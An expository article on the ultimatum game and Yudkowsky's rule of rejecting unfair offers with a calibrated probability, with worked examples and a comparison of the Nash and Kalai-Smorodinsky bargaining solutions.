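# Fairness-based bargaining: rejecting unfair offers with calibrated probability

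## The ultimatum game and why exaggerated demands pay

Fairness-based bargaining is a policy for answering offers when two parties must agree on how to divide something that neither can have alone. A bargainer who follows it always accepts an offer that is at least fair. They accept a worse offer with a probability just low enough that the other side expects to gain nothing by asking for more than its fair share. The policy belongs to bargaining theory, the part of economics and game theory that studies how people divide the gains from cooperation. Eliezer Yudkowsky presented it in *Ultimatum Game* (2016) as an answer to a puzzle about one of the simplest bargaining problems.

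In the ultimatum game, an experimenter puts up $10 for two players to split. The offerer proposes a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share. Otherwise both get nothing, and there is no second round. The demand is the share the offerer proposes to keep, so a demand of $6 and an offer of $4 are the same proposal. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported the first laboratory test in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. People in such experiments often reject low offers. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that because the sum is fixed, the players can waste money only by failing to agree.

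### The same problem in a used-car sale

Yudkowsky's everyday version is a used-car sale in a small town with one seller and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer. Any price between those figures leaves both better off than they would be without a deal, and their combined gain, called the surplus, is always $3,000. The price only determines how they divide it. At $6,500, each gains $1,500. At $5,300, the seller gains $300 and the buyer $2,700, the same division as $1 and $9 in the laboratory game. A buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300 therefore puts the seller in the responder's position.

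The ultimatum game doesn't match a car sale exactly, since car buyers and sellers can make counteroffers and may have reputations to protect. Yudkowsky thinks the game fits even better when there is no market price or rival bid, as when a union that can shut down a company negotiates with the company's management.

Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) defines a bargaining situation as one in which the parties have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over exactly how. Its example is a house worth £50,000 to its owner and £70,000 to a would-be buyer. Both want the sale to happen, but the owner wants £69,000 and the buyer wants to pay £51,000.

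The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the two sides get if they make no deal. In the ultimatum game it is zero for each player. In the car sale, no deal means the seller keeps the car and the buyer keeps the money, and the disagreement point is again zero for each because the surplus counts only gains beyond what they already have. When the two sides have better alternatives to a deal, they have less to bargain over. Muthoo imagines that if the talks over the house broke down, the owner would gain £3,000 by selling to someone else and the buyer would gain £7,000 by buying a different house. Only £10,000 of the £20,000 surplus then depends on a deal between them, and the price has to fall between £53,000 and £63,000.

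### Expected value, utility and the Pareto frontier

An offerer faces a gamble when the responder sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects the same offer. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If the offerer demands $6 and the responder accepts three times in four, the offerer expects 0.75 × $6 = $4.50. The responder is playing a mixed strategy, which means setting the odds of each action beforehand and then using a die or a random number to choose one.

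Money is a rough measure of what people want, so theorists usually work with utility, a number for each outcome that represents how strongly a person prefers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the basic slogan of expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". *Utility function*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, shows how this can differ from maximising expected money. Most people would rather have $1,000,000 for certain than an even chance of $2,000,010, although the gamble pays $5 more on average. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, $1,000,000 a utility of 1 and $2,000,010 a utility of 1.2, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 and the certain million has a utility of 1.

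Utility has no natural unit or zero. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, notes that if a function *u* represents someone's preferences, then so does *au + b* for any positive *a*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the same temperature. Nash sets the zero at the disagreement point, but the unit stays arbitrary, which makes it hard to define fairness as equal utility. Suppose a deal gives two people 12 units each. Halving the unit for one of them changes the result to 24 and 12 without changing either person's choices. In a $10 game the difficulty is mild, because the tenth dollar is worth about as much to most people as the first, so both sides can count dollars instead.

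The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which neither side can gain unless the other loses. Every accepted split of the $10 lies on it, including $9 for one player and $1 for the other. CORE Econ's *The ultimatum game*, a textbook chapter, describes the most lopsided deal as efficient in this sense but unfair. Rejection lies off the frontier, and so does a gamble between a deal and no deal. A responder who accepts an even split only half the time leaves each side with an expected $2.50 when both could have had $5. Any policy that sometimes rejects offers reduces the expected total in this way whenever someone makes an offer it might reject.

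### Why a responder who accepts everything gets $1

Accepting every offer hurts the responder because it affects what the offerer proposes. An offerer who foresees that the responder will accept anything can demand more without risking rejection, and each extra dollar demanded is an extra dollar of income. In a game that uses whole dollars, the offerer therefore demands $9, and the responder accepts the remaining $1 because it is better than nothing.

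Standard game theory gives the same figure, in two steps. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Güth and Kocher note that in the ultimatum game, every possible division of the money is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. For example, if the responder accepts $5 or more and rejects anything lower, and the offerer offers $5, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The same is true if $5 is replaced with $2 or $9.

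Subgame perfection is a stricter standard that removes nearly all of these equilibria. It requires each player's strategy to be the best available from every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to see. The standard can be checked by backward induction, which Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define as finding the best choice at the last move, taking that choice as given, and working back towards the start. In the ultimatum game, the responder moves last. Refusing a $1 offer costs the responder $1, so a responder who cares only about money accepts it. By this standard, the threat to refuse anything under $5 is empty, and the offerer can ignore it. The same objection applies to any policy that sometimes turns down money, including calibrated rejection.

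Osborne's *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2004) shows that when players can divide the money as finely as they like, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is an offer of zero to a responder who accepts every offer. There is no equilibrium in which the responder refuses only zero, because the offerer could always do better by halving any positive offer. If the money can only be divided into whole dollars, an offer of $1 to a responder who refuses only $0 is also an equilibrium, which is why the usual prediction is $1. Osborne attributes the one-sided result to the one-sided rules, and adds that allowing counteroffers can make it less one-sided under some circumstances.

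The same weakness appears outside take-it-or-leave-it offers. Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* illustrates it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and mutual defection gives each 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over four rounds, steady cooperation gives each player 12 and steady defection gives each 8. Suppose the players can inspect each other's decision procedures, and one proposes to defect in a single round while the other cooperates in all four. The steady cooperator would get 9 and the occasional defector 14. This outcome is on the Pareto frontier, and the cooperator does better than the 8 from steady defection. But if others can see that a player would accept 9, they will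 never offer that player 12. Yudkowsky considers it obvious that a rational player should refuse the proposal.

### Why a responder with a fixed threshold loses good deals

The simplest way to refuse unfair offers is to reject everything below $5. An offerer who foresees this and agrees that $5 is fair knows that a lower offer would earn them nothing. They propose an even split, so no money goes to waste.

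The threshold causes trouble when the two players honestly disagree about what is fair. In Yudkowsky's example, the offerer sincerely thinks that the responder's fair share is $4.99. A purely selfish offerer who knew about the threshold would add the missing cent. But this offerer may also be guarding against exploitation, and may refuse to pay more than looks fair because giving way would reward anyone who inflated a claim. The offer stays at $4.99, the responder rejects it, and neither player gets any of the $10. The responder has given up $4.99 to deter greed, although the offerer wasn't being greedy.

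In the laboratory both players know they are splitting $10, but a car's value to its buyer is harder to observe, which makes small disagreements much more likely. Suppose the buyer expects to spend $100 on repairs that the seller doesn't know about. The car is then worth $7,900 to the buyer, and the price that splits the gains evenly is $6,450. The seller still thinks the car is worth $8,000 to the buyer and holds out for $6,500. If neither changes their price, the sale fails and they lose a surplus of $2,900 because of a $50 disagreement.

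Adding some slack to the threshold doesn't solve this. If a responder accepts offers down to $4.90 to allow for honest mistakes, every offerer who knows that has a reason to offer exactly $4.90 and keep the extra ten cents. Someone who sincerely believes $4.89 is fair still gets refused.

The payoffs of the two simple policies, offerer's first, look like this:

| Offer | Responder accepts everything | Responder rejects anything below $5 |
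|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $5.00 and $5.00 | $5.00 and $5.00 |
| $4.99 | $5.01 and $4.99 | nothing for either |
| $4.00 | $6.00 and $4.00 | nothing for either |
| $1.00 | $9.00 and $1.00 | nothing for either |

If the responder accepts every offer, the offerer earns more by offering less. Rejecting every offer below a threshold removes this incentive by cutting the offerer's payoff to zero, but a much smaller cut would be enough. To make a demand of $6 unattractive, the responder only has to bring the offerer's expected payoff below the $5 from an even split.

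### The design problem and its two assumptions

The responder needs a policy that removes the gain from making unfair offers while losing as few deals as possible. A mixed strategy, which accepts unfair offers only some of the time, can do this. If the responder accepts a $4 offer three times in four, the offerer can expect only $4.50 from demanding $6, so the demand doesn't pay. Most such offers still end in a deal. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* says that the random refusals encourage fair offers without ruling out deals between parties whose ideas of fairness differ slightly. An acceptance rate of three in four is lower than necessary, and a short formula gives the highest rate that still removes the gain from unfair offers.

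All of this assumes that the offerer can foresee how the responder will answer. Rejecting a greedy offer gains the responder nothing, and the prospect of rejection discourages such an offer only if the offerer considered it when choosing what to offer. Yudkowsky therefore assumes that the two parties know each other's decision procedures and can predict each other by simulation, proof or ordinary reasoning.

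Human bargainers can make their policy known by announcing it. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee at a financial technology company recounts telling a manager that the probability of staying after the annual review would be 100% with the top rating, 90% with an average one, 70% with a below-average one and 50% with a place on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, so the employee rolled a ten-sided die, and the result was to stay. A commenter objected that the idea assumes a lot about communication and reliable commitment. Those assumptions are doubtful in the standard laboratory game, where the players meet once, cannot talk and know little about each other. The offerer can at best guess the other player's policy from how people in general behave.

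The policy also takes a fair split as given, so something else has to define it. Incentives alone don't single out $5, because an offerer who cares only about money will hand over $9 if they foresee that the responder will insist on it. Yudkowsky uses this point to argue against treating refusal as a useful tantrum, since someone throwing a tantrum could as easily hold out for $9 as for $5. His 2013 post openly assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome, partly because utilities provide no built-in way to divide things equally. Bargaining theory offers several candidate definitions, chiefly the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Most people would readily call $5 a fair share of $10 that neither player earned. The car is harder, since a seller who spent a month restoring it may not see $6,500 as an even split.

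## Setting the rejection probability

The calculation starts from the offerer's side. Let F be the offerer's fair share, D the share they demand, and d what they get if there is no deal. If the responder accepts the demand with probability p, the offerer gets D with probability p and d otherwise, so the demand has an expected payoff of pD + (1 − p)d. A fair offer would have brought in F for certain, because the responder always accepts fair offers. The demand therefore doesn't pay as long as

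pD + (1 − p)d < F.

Subtracting d from both sides and dividing by D − d gives

p < (F − d) / (D − d).

The right-hand side is the break-even acceptance probability, at which an unfair demand gives the offerer the same expected gain as a fair deal. It equals the offerer's gain from a fair deal divided by their gain from the deal they demand. If the demand would double the offerer's gain, the responder must accept it less than half the time.

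In the $10 game, F is $5 and d is zero, so the break-even rate is simply 5/D. At that rate the two sides can expect the following:

| Demand | Offer | Break-even acceptance probability | Offerer expects | Responder expects | Expected loss from rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | none |
| $6 | $4 | 83.3% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | $3 | 71.4% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
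| $8 | $2 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | $1 | 55.6% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

A responder can accept a $1 offer more than half the time without giving anyone a reason to offer $1, because a rejection costs a greedy offerer more than a moderate one. Someone who demands $9 loses $9 when rejected, so each extra dollar demanded requires a smaller increase in the rejection rate. The first dollar demanded above the fair share lowers the break-even acceptance rate by 17 percentage points, and the fourth lowers it by only 7.

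Since the offerer breaks even in every row, the responder bears the whole loss. A $4 offer is worth $4 to someone who always takes it and $3.33 to someone who accepts it at the break-even rate. The responder gives up that 67 cents so that offerers have no reason to prefer offering $4 to offering $5.

The disagreement payoff matters more than the formula might suggest. In Muthoo's house sale, the owner could gain £3,000 by selling to someone else. An even split of what remains puts the price at £58,000, a gain of £8,000 for the owner. Suppose the owner asks for £60,000, a gain of £10,000. The buyer, the responder here, should accept less than (8,000 − 3,000)/(10,000 − 3,000) of the time, or about 71%. A buyer who forgot the owner's other option would calculate 8,000/10,000, or 80%. At that rate, the owner expects 0.8 × £10,000 + 0.2 × £3,000 = £8,600, £600 more than the fair price would bring.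 When the offerer has a better alternative, a rejection hurts less, so the responder has to reject more often. A chance to make a second offer is also such an alternative.

### The Arbital curve

At exactly the break-even rate, an offerer loses nothing by asking for more. Yudkowsky therefore sets the rate slightly lower. *Ultimatum Game* appeared on Arbital, a website of technical explanations, and its example of a suitable policy is to accept a demand of D with probability

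p = (5/D)^1.01.

Raising a fraction to a power above 1 makes it smaller. For a demand of $6, this lowers the acceptance rate from 83.33% to 83.18%, so the expected payoffs are $4.99 for the offerer (6 × 0.8318) and $3.33 for the responder. Yudkowsky gives $4.98 and $3.32 because he rounds the probability to 83% before multiplying.

The offerer's expected payoff on this curve is D × (5/D)^1.01, which simplifies to 5 × (5/D)^0.01. It falls slowly as the demand rises, from $4.991 at $6 to $4.983 at $7, $4.977 at $8 and $4.971 at $9. This slope gives the offerer a small reason to stay close to the fair split. If every unfair demand gave the offerer an expected $4.99, $5 would still be the best offer, but an offerer who had already decided against an even split would have no reason to ask for $6 instead of $9. That choice matters a great deal to the responder, since a $4 offer is worth $3.33 in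 expectation and a $1 offer only 55 cents.

The curve also has no jump at the fair share. The responder accepts $4.99 about 99.8% of the time, so a one-cent disagreement costs the two players together about two cents on average, instead of the full $10 lost under a fixed threshold. A simpler policy would subtract one percentage point from the break-even acceptance rate. The proposer's expected payoff would still fall as the demand rises, from $4.94 for a demand of $6 to $4.91 for a demand of $9, but the policy would add a full percentage point to the rejection rate even when the two sides are a cent apart.

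The argument doesn't require the exponent to be 1.01. If d isn't zero, the acceptance probability is the general break-even ratio (F − d)/(D − d) raised to a power. With a power of 1, the offerer is exactly indifferent between making a fair offer and an unfair one. With a power of 2, the responder accepts a $4 offer 69% of the time, and the offerer gets $4.17 on average. As the power grows without limit, the curve approaches the fixed threshold.

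### Three policies that deter, and what they waste

Like the calibrated curve, a hard cut-off at $5 makes $5 the best offer. So does a rule with no explicit fair share, where the responder accepts a fraction x of the money with probability x. The offerer's expected payoff is then 10 × (1 − x) × x, which is largest at x = 1/2 because the product of two fractions that add up to 1 is largest when they are equal. The table gives the responder's acceptance rate under each policy, followed by the offerer's expected payoff.

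| Offer | Hard cut-off at $5 | Accept a fraction x with probability x | Arbital curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100%, $5.00 | 50%, $2.50 | 100%, $5.00 |
| $4 | 0%, nothing | 40%, $2.40 | 83%, $4.99 |
| $3 | 0%, nothing | 30%, $2.10 | 71%, $4.98 |
| $2 | 0%, nothing | 20%, $1.60 | 62%, $4.98 |
| $1 | 0%, nothing | 10%, $0.90 | 55%, $4.97 |

The offerer's payoff is highest in the top row of every column, but the policies waste very different amounts. A responder who accepts x with probability x rejects half of all fair offers. Always accepting $5 or more would fix that, but the responder would still reject 60 of every 100 offers of $4, compared with all 100 under the hard cut-off and 17 under the Arbital curve. The responder's expected payoff from a $4 offer is $0 under the cut-off, $1.60 under the x rule and $3.33 under the curve.

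Some random policies don't lead the offerer to propose an even split. In the discussion of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, someone suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share on offer. Someone pointed out in reply that the offerer's best response is to offer two thirds of the money. The responder then accepts $6.67 four times in nine, for an expected $2.96, and the offerer expects $1.48. Although the responder is offered more than half, their expected payoff is less than the $5 that either the cut-off or the Arbital curve would have secured.

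A commenter there also objected that published odds can't extract a better offer than a fixed threshold. This is true when the offerer knows the policy, agrees on what is fair and wants only money, because both the threshold and the curve then lead to an offer of $5 and no rejections. The curve does better only when an unfair offer arrives anyway. The commenter added that random acceptance gives over-optimistic offerers a reason to gamble on unfair offers. This is a weakness of a curve as gentle as Arbital's, and the remedy is to reject somewhat more often.

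### How large the safety margin should be

The safety margin is the distance between the responder's acceptance rate and the break-even rate. On the Arbital curve, the margin for a $6 demand is about a sixth of a percentage point, so making that demand costs the offerer less than a cent in expectation. Such a small penalty deters only an offerer who knows the acceptance rate almost exactly. An offerer who believes the responder accepts $4 offers 84% of the time expects $5.04 from making one.

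Soft responders create the same problem even when offerers estimate perfectly. Yudkowsky considers a responder who accepts $3 offers 70% of the time, which gives the offerer $4.90 on average, just short of the $5 fair share. Softer responders in the population accept $3 offers 90% of the time, which gives the offerer $6.30 on average. An offerer who can't tell them apart expects $4.90 plus $1.40 times the chance that the responder is soft. If more than 1 responder in 14 is soft, this exceeds $5, so offering $3 is more profitable than offering a fair split.

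The firmer responders can make up for this by rejecting more. If a fraction w of the population accepts a demand at rate s, and the disagreement payoff is zero, everyone else has to accept it at a rate below (F/D − ws)/(1 − w). For a $3 offer, this limit falls from 71.4% to 69.4% with one soft responder in ten, and to 66.8% with one in five. But if three responders in five accept everything, a demand of $9 earns at least 0.6 × $9 = $5.40 whatever the others do, and rejecting more often only wastes money. A responder whom the offerer can recognise avoids this problem, because the offerer can go by that person's policy rather than the population average. This gives a responder a reason to announce the policy in advance, as the employee did before the annual review.

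Mistakes about the offerer's alternatives also require a margin. In the house sale, suppose the buyer still treats £58,000 as fair but doesn't know whether the owner's other option is worth £3,000 or £5,000. If it is worth £5,000, the break-even rate for the £60,000 demand is 60% instead of 71%. Accepting 70% of the time deters an owner whose alternative is worth £3,000, but one whose alternative is worth £5,000 can expect £8,500 from making the demand. To deter both, the buyer must accept less than 60% of the time, which is stricter than necessary if the alternative is worth only £3,000.

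A wider margin costs the responder money only when an offer is unfair. If the offerer demands $6, each extra percentage point of rejection costs the offerer 6 cents and the responder 4 cents. If the demand is $9, it costs the offerer 9 cents and the responder 1 cent. Because deterring worse offers costs the responder less, it makes sense for the margin to widen as demands grow, and much faster than it does on the Arbital curve.

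The best margin depends on why people make unfair offers. Suppose offerers can offer only $5 or $4, and half of them know the responder's acceptance rate exactly. Another 40% overestimate it by eight points, and the last 10% offer $4 regardless because they sincerely think it fair. A responder who accepts $4 offers 83% of the time deters only the well-informed half and earns $4.16 on average. Accepting them 74% of the time also deters those who overestimate the rate, and raises the average to $4.80. Rejecting every $4 offer deters nobody else and loses all the deals with the sincere 10%, so the average falls to $4.50. If more offerers sincerely disagreed about what is fair and fewer overestimated the acceptance rate, the best margin would be smaller.

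### Risk attitude and unknown payoffs

All these rates treat the offerer as someone who cares only about the average amount of money. Many people would give up some of that average for certainty. For them, the risk of rejection is a punishment in itself, and the responder can afford to accept more often. If u is the offerer's utility function, the condition becomes

p < (u(F) − u(d)) / (u(D) − u(d)).

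The arbitrary unit and zero of the utility scale cancel out of this ratio, so the responder can set the rate without comparing the two sides' utilities. Choosing F may still require such a comparison.

Suppose the offerer's utility is the square root of their winnings, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The break-even rate for a demand of $6 is then √5/√6, or 91%. If the offerer instead enjoys risk, and their utility is the square of their winnings, the rate for the same demand is 25/36, or 69%.

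| Demand | Risk-seeking (square) | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 69% | 83% | 91% |
| $7 | 51% | 71% | 85% |
| $8 | 39% | 63% | 79% |
| $9 | 31% | 56% | 75% |

A responder who mistakes a risk-neutral offerer for a cautious one, and so accepts $4 offers 90% of the time, makes demanding $6 worth $5.40 on average. Treating a cautious offerer as risk-neutral still deters them, and only leads to some unnecessary rejections. Either mistake is likely to be small with $10 at stake, but could be considerable with a house or a year's wages.

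In Hwang's (2024) model in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, the offerer's attitude to risk determines whether they gamble. One player makes a series of proposals that the other can veto, and neither knows the other's type. Hwang finds equilibria in which a risk-seeking proposer makes offers that may provoke a veto, and others in which a risk-averse proposer avoids them. Risk aversion can also affect how the surplus is split. In Rasmusen's (2020) model, each player chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always brings more risk of a breakdown. Two identical players split the surplus evenly, but if one is more risk-averse, that player gets a smaller share. Under calibrated rejection, however, a cautious offerer who makes fair offers gets as much as a bold one, as long as the responder's idea of the fair split stays the same.

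A responder may know the price but have little idea what the deal is worth to the other side. Suppose a used-car buyer considers $6,500 fair and the seller asks for $7,000. If the seller would gain G from a sale at the fair price, the break-even acceptance rate is G/(G + 500). With the $1,500 gain in Yudkowsky's example, it is 75%. If the buyer knows only that G is between $500 and $2,500, the break-even rate could be anything from 50% to 83%, so only an acceptance rate below 50% is certain to deter the seller. If G could be close to zero, no positive rate is certain to work.

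A buyer who insists on certainty must then refuse every price above $6,500, which brings back all the losses of the hard cut-off. The buyer may do better to tolerate a little exploitation. Accepting $7,000 just under 70% of the time removes the incentive to ask for it from every seller who would gain more than about $1,170 from a fair sale. Sellers who would gain less could still profit by asking for more, and whether that matters depends on how common they are.

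### Where the rule came from

Yudkowsky first suggested the rule in private discussion, in response to a proof by Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong had shown that a bargaining solution can't both be on the Pareto frontier and give the other side no incentive to lie about its utility function. Yudkowsky accepted outcomes slightly inside the frontier to remove that incentive. A 2013 proposal had already done this without randomisation. *Ultimatum Game* describes the rule as informal, because nobody had derived it from first principles, and adds that economists may well have published something similar.

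Yudkowsky later put the rule into *planecrash*, a long work of online fiction that Glowfic Wiki credits to lintamande and Iarwain (Yudkowsky's pen name). In the story, children learn to divide twelve sweets. A child who is offered five accepts with slightly less than 6/7 probability, so that the other child expects slightly less than six. For an offer of four, the probability is a little further below 6/8. Their teachers insist that this isn't retaliation, since the unfair offer may be an honest mistake. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes the passage with the numbers changed to fit a $10 game. The employee's odds of staying in the job came from the same rule.

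In 2024, Mikhail Samin extended the rule to threats and ultimatums in general. One of Samin's examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the fair outcome is worth 2 to each. The break-even formula gives a swerving probability of (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), or just over 97%. A driver can therefore swerve 97% of the time against someone who has committed to going straight, and the 3% chance of a crash, which is much worse than any deal, still leaves that person worse off than cooperating would.

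Bargaining theorists had arrived at the same threshold decades earlier while asking which of two bargainers will give way. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes the "risk limit" that Harsanyi used in 1977, building on a conjecture Zeuthen made in 1930. The limit is the highest probability of disagreement that a player would accept to pursue a claim rather than take the other side's proposal. For a claim of $6 and a proposal of $5, it is 1 − 5/6, or one in six, which is the break-even rejection rate. In the paper's own model, each player commits to resisting an ultimatum with a probability they choose, and whoever chooses the lower probability gets to propose a compromise, so players have a reason to resist no more than they need to.

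The closest precedent is an argument about threats that Thomas Schelling made in a 1959 RAND paper and then in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In games of pure conflict, such as poker, players randomise to keep their opponents guessing. Schelling (1980) points out that when players also share interests, it often helps to be predictable. They can then randomise to divide something that comes in only one size. A rejection destroys the whole deal, but a one-in-six chance of rejection works as a rejection one-sixth the size.

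Schelling's main example is a game between two players called Row and Column. Column gets 0 by complying with Row's wishes. Defying Row gets Column 1 if Row lets it pass, but Column loses X if Row carries out a threat that hurts them both. A threat to punish defiance with probability π works if (1 − π) − πX < 0, or π > 1/(1 + X). In the $10 game, complying means offering $5. An offerer who demands $6 stands to gain $1 over the fair share or lose $5, so X is 5 and the responder must reject more than one time in six, the same threshold as in the break-even rule.

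Schelling recommends the lowest probability that works, because some threats fail. The other player may not have heard the threat, may have made a commitment of their own, or may have unusual preferences. Suppose again that the only possible offers are $5 and $4, and that one offerer in four will offer $4 whatever happens. A responder who accepts everything gets $4. A responder who always rejects $4 averages $3.75, which is worse than making no threat. One who rejects $4 just over one time in six averages about $4.58. The textbook chapter *Brinkmanship*, which applies the idea to the Cuban missile crisis, also advises using the smallest threat that works, and making a large threat probabilistic if nothing smaller is available. It adds that people must arrange in advance to lose some control over the outcome, since they wouldn't choose to carry out the threat when the time came.

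Neither Schelling nor the formula requires the threat to serve a fair outcome. A responder who thought they deserved $8 would set F at $2 and accept an even split less than 40% of the time.

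## Choosing the fair split: the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

The arithmetic behind that $8 claim is correct, so any objection has to be to the fair share it starts from, which calibrated rejection takes as an input. Bargaining theorists have worked mostly on that input. *Barganing solutions* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a bargaining solution as a function that assigns one feasible outcome to every bargaining problem, based on the payoffs the two sides could reach together and the payoffs they get without a deal. The break-even formula covers the separate question of how to respond when someone demands more than that outcome gives them.

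Nash proposed the best-known solution in 1950, and Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed its main rival in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that either solution can be read as a prediction of what rational bargainers will agree on or as a recommendation, like an arbitrator's ruling. Nash intended a prediction, although his paper also calls the outcome a fair bargain. A responder who wants a standard for rejecting offers needs to read the solution as a recommendation.

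### Two answers to the same bargain

Suppose A and B can use a machine for ten hours if they agree on how to divide the time, and can't use it at all otherwise. An hour is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, but B has only five hours of work. A and B each measure utility in their own units, so A's 1 and B's 2 aren't comparable.

With A's payoff first, the possible outcomes fill a four-sided area with corners at (0, 0), (0, 10), (5, 10) and (10, 0). The disagreement point is (0, 0). The Pareto frontier is the edge from (5, 10) to (10, 0). Each extra hour for A on this edge lowers B's payoff by 2, so when A gets a, B gets 20 − 2a.

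The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. On the frontier the product is a(20 − 2a), which is largest when a is 5. Each side gets five hours, for payoffs of (5, 10) and a product of 50.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from the most each side could get without leaving the other worse off than no deal, which here is 10 for A and 10 for B. It picks the frontier outcome at which both get the same fraction of their maximum, so a must equal 20 − 2a and the payoffs are (6.67, 6.67). A gets 6 hours and 40 minutes and B gets 3 hours and 20 minutes. This gives each side two thirds of its maximum, whereas the Nash solution gives A half of its maximum and B all of its maximum.

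Sincere players can still reject each other's offers if they disagree about which point is fair. Suppose B considers the Nash point fair and A demands the Kalai-Smorodinsky point. B thinks A's fair share is 5, but A demands 6.67, so B accepts just under 75% of the time. A then expects just under 5, and B expects about the same, because B's share of the Kalai-Smorodinsky point is also 6.67. Now suppose A considers the Kalai-Smorodinsky point fair and B demands the Nash point. A accepts just under two thirds of the time, so B expects about 6.67 and A about 3.33, although A could have had 5 by always accepting.

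The two solutions can be much closer than this. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have nine small items between them and no money, so they barter. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If they can also agree on lotteries, the most Bill could gain without making Jack worse off is 18, and the most Jack could gain without making Bill worse off is 8.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 62% of his maximum, or about 11.2 for Bill and 5.3 for Jack. They can reach it by making the same trade with a 14% chance that Jack keeps the knife. If Bill considered the Nash solution fair, he could deter Jack from demanding the Kalai-Smorodinsky split by rejecting that demand just over 5% of the time.

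### The axioms and the one in dispute

Theorists derive both solutions from axioms, which are properties that a solution should have in any bargain. Both solutions share three axioms. Pareto optimality requires the outcome to lie on the Pareto frontier. Symmetry requires equal payoffs when the bargain looks the same from both sides, which Nash describes as an assumption of equal bargaining skill. Scale invariance requires the deal to stay the same if someone measures their utility in different units or from a different zero.

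These three axioms are enough to settle simple cases. If B had work for all ten hours, the frontier would be a straight line from (0, 20) to (10, 0). Halving B's units makes the problem symmetric, so any solution that satisfies the axioms must pick the midpoint, (5, 10).

If B's workload falls to five hours, every outcome worth more than 10 to B disappears, but (5, 10) is still possible. Nash's fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the solution to stay the same when other options disappear, so the solution for the four-cornered set must be (5, 10). Nash's general proof works the same way. It rescales the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1), encloses the possible outcomes in a larger symmetric set whose solution must be (1, 1), and then removes the extra outcomes.

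Kalai and Smorodinsky replace this axiom with individual monotonicity, which says that new options shouldn't leave a player with less if the other side's best possible payoff stays the same. The Nash solution violates this. Suppose B has slow equipment. B's first 3 hours and 20 minutes are worth 2 an hour and the rest only half a unit an hour, so B needs all ten hours to reach 10. The set of outcomes is then symmetric, and both solutions give (6.67, 6.67). Now B buys faster equipment and can do everything in five hours, which produces the original four-cornered set. Under the Nash solution, A's payoff drops from 6.67 to 5, so A gives up an hour and 40 minutes even though B needs less time than before. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A keeps 6.67.

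No solution can satisfy both axioms along with the other three. In the four-cornered set, independence requires (5, 10), but monotonicity requires at least 6.67 for each player. In *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, Rachmilevitch calls a solution standard if it satisfies the other three axioms, with a slightly weaker form of Pareto optimality. The Nash solution is the only standard solution that satisfies independence, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies monotonicity.

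Nash defends independence by imagining two people who agree that a certain bargain would be fair. They should be willing to rule out any outcome outside a smaller set that contains that bargain, since they weren't going to choose those outcomes anyway. The usual objection is that an option can matter without being chosen. When B has work for all ten hours, B can offer to stop asking for ten if A does the same. Once the workload has fallen, B has less to give up in return for A's concession, and it isn't obvious that the fair split should stay the same.

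The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has its own awkward results. When B's workload falls from ten hours to five, B's share of the machine falls from five hours to 3 hours and 20 minutes, although B could still use all five. B also gains nothing from having faster equipment. The choice between the two solutions depends on whether the most a person could hope for should affect what they get. If it should, 10 for B and 5 for A looks lopsided. Otherwise, A has little reason to complain about getting half the machine's time.

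Scale invariance is less controversial among theorists, but it also has a drawback. *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining* (Bastianello and LiCalzi, 2018) gives an example in which two risk-neutral people bargain over a prize worth 1 euro to one of them and x euros to the other. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both divide it the same way whether x is 1 or 1,000. Kalai's egalitarian solution of 1977 drops scale invariance and gives both sides equal gains. It also guarantees that nobody loses when new options appear, even if the other side's best payoff rises. But someone has to decide how A's units compare with B's. With the current units, the egalitarian solution gives A 6.67 hours. If each of B's hours counts as 4 instead of 2, it gives A 8.

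Dropping symmetry instead produces the weighted Nash solutions, which raise each side's gain to a power representing that side's bargaining strength. If A has two thirds of the bargaining strength in the machine example, A gets 6.67, the same as the Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff.

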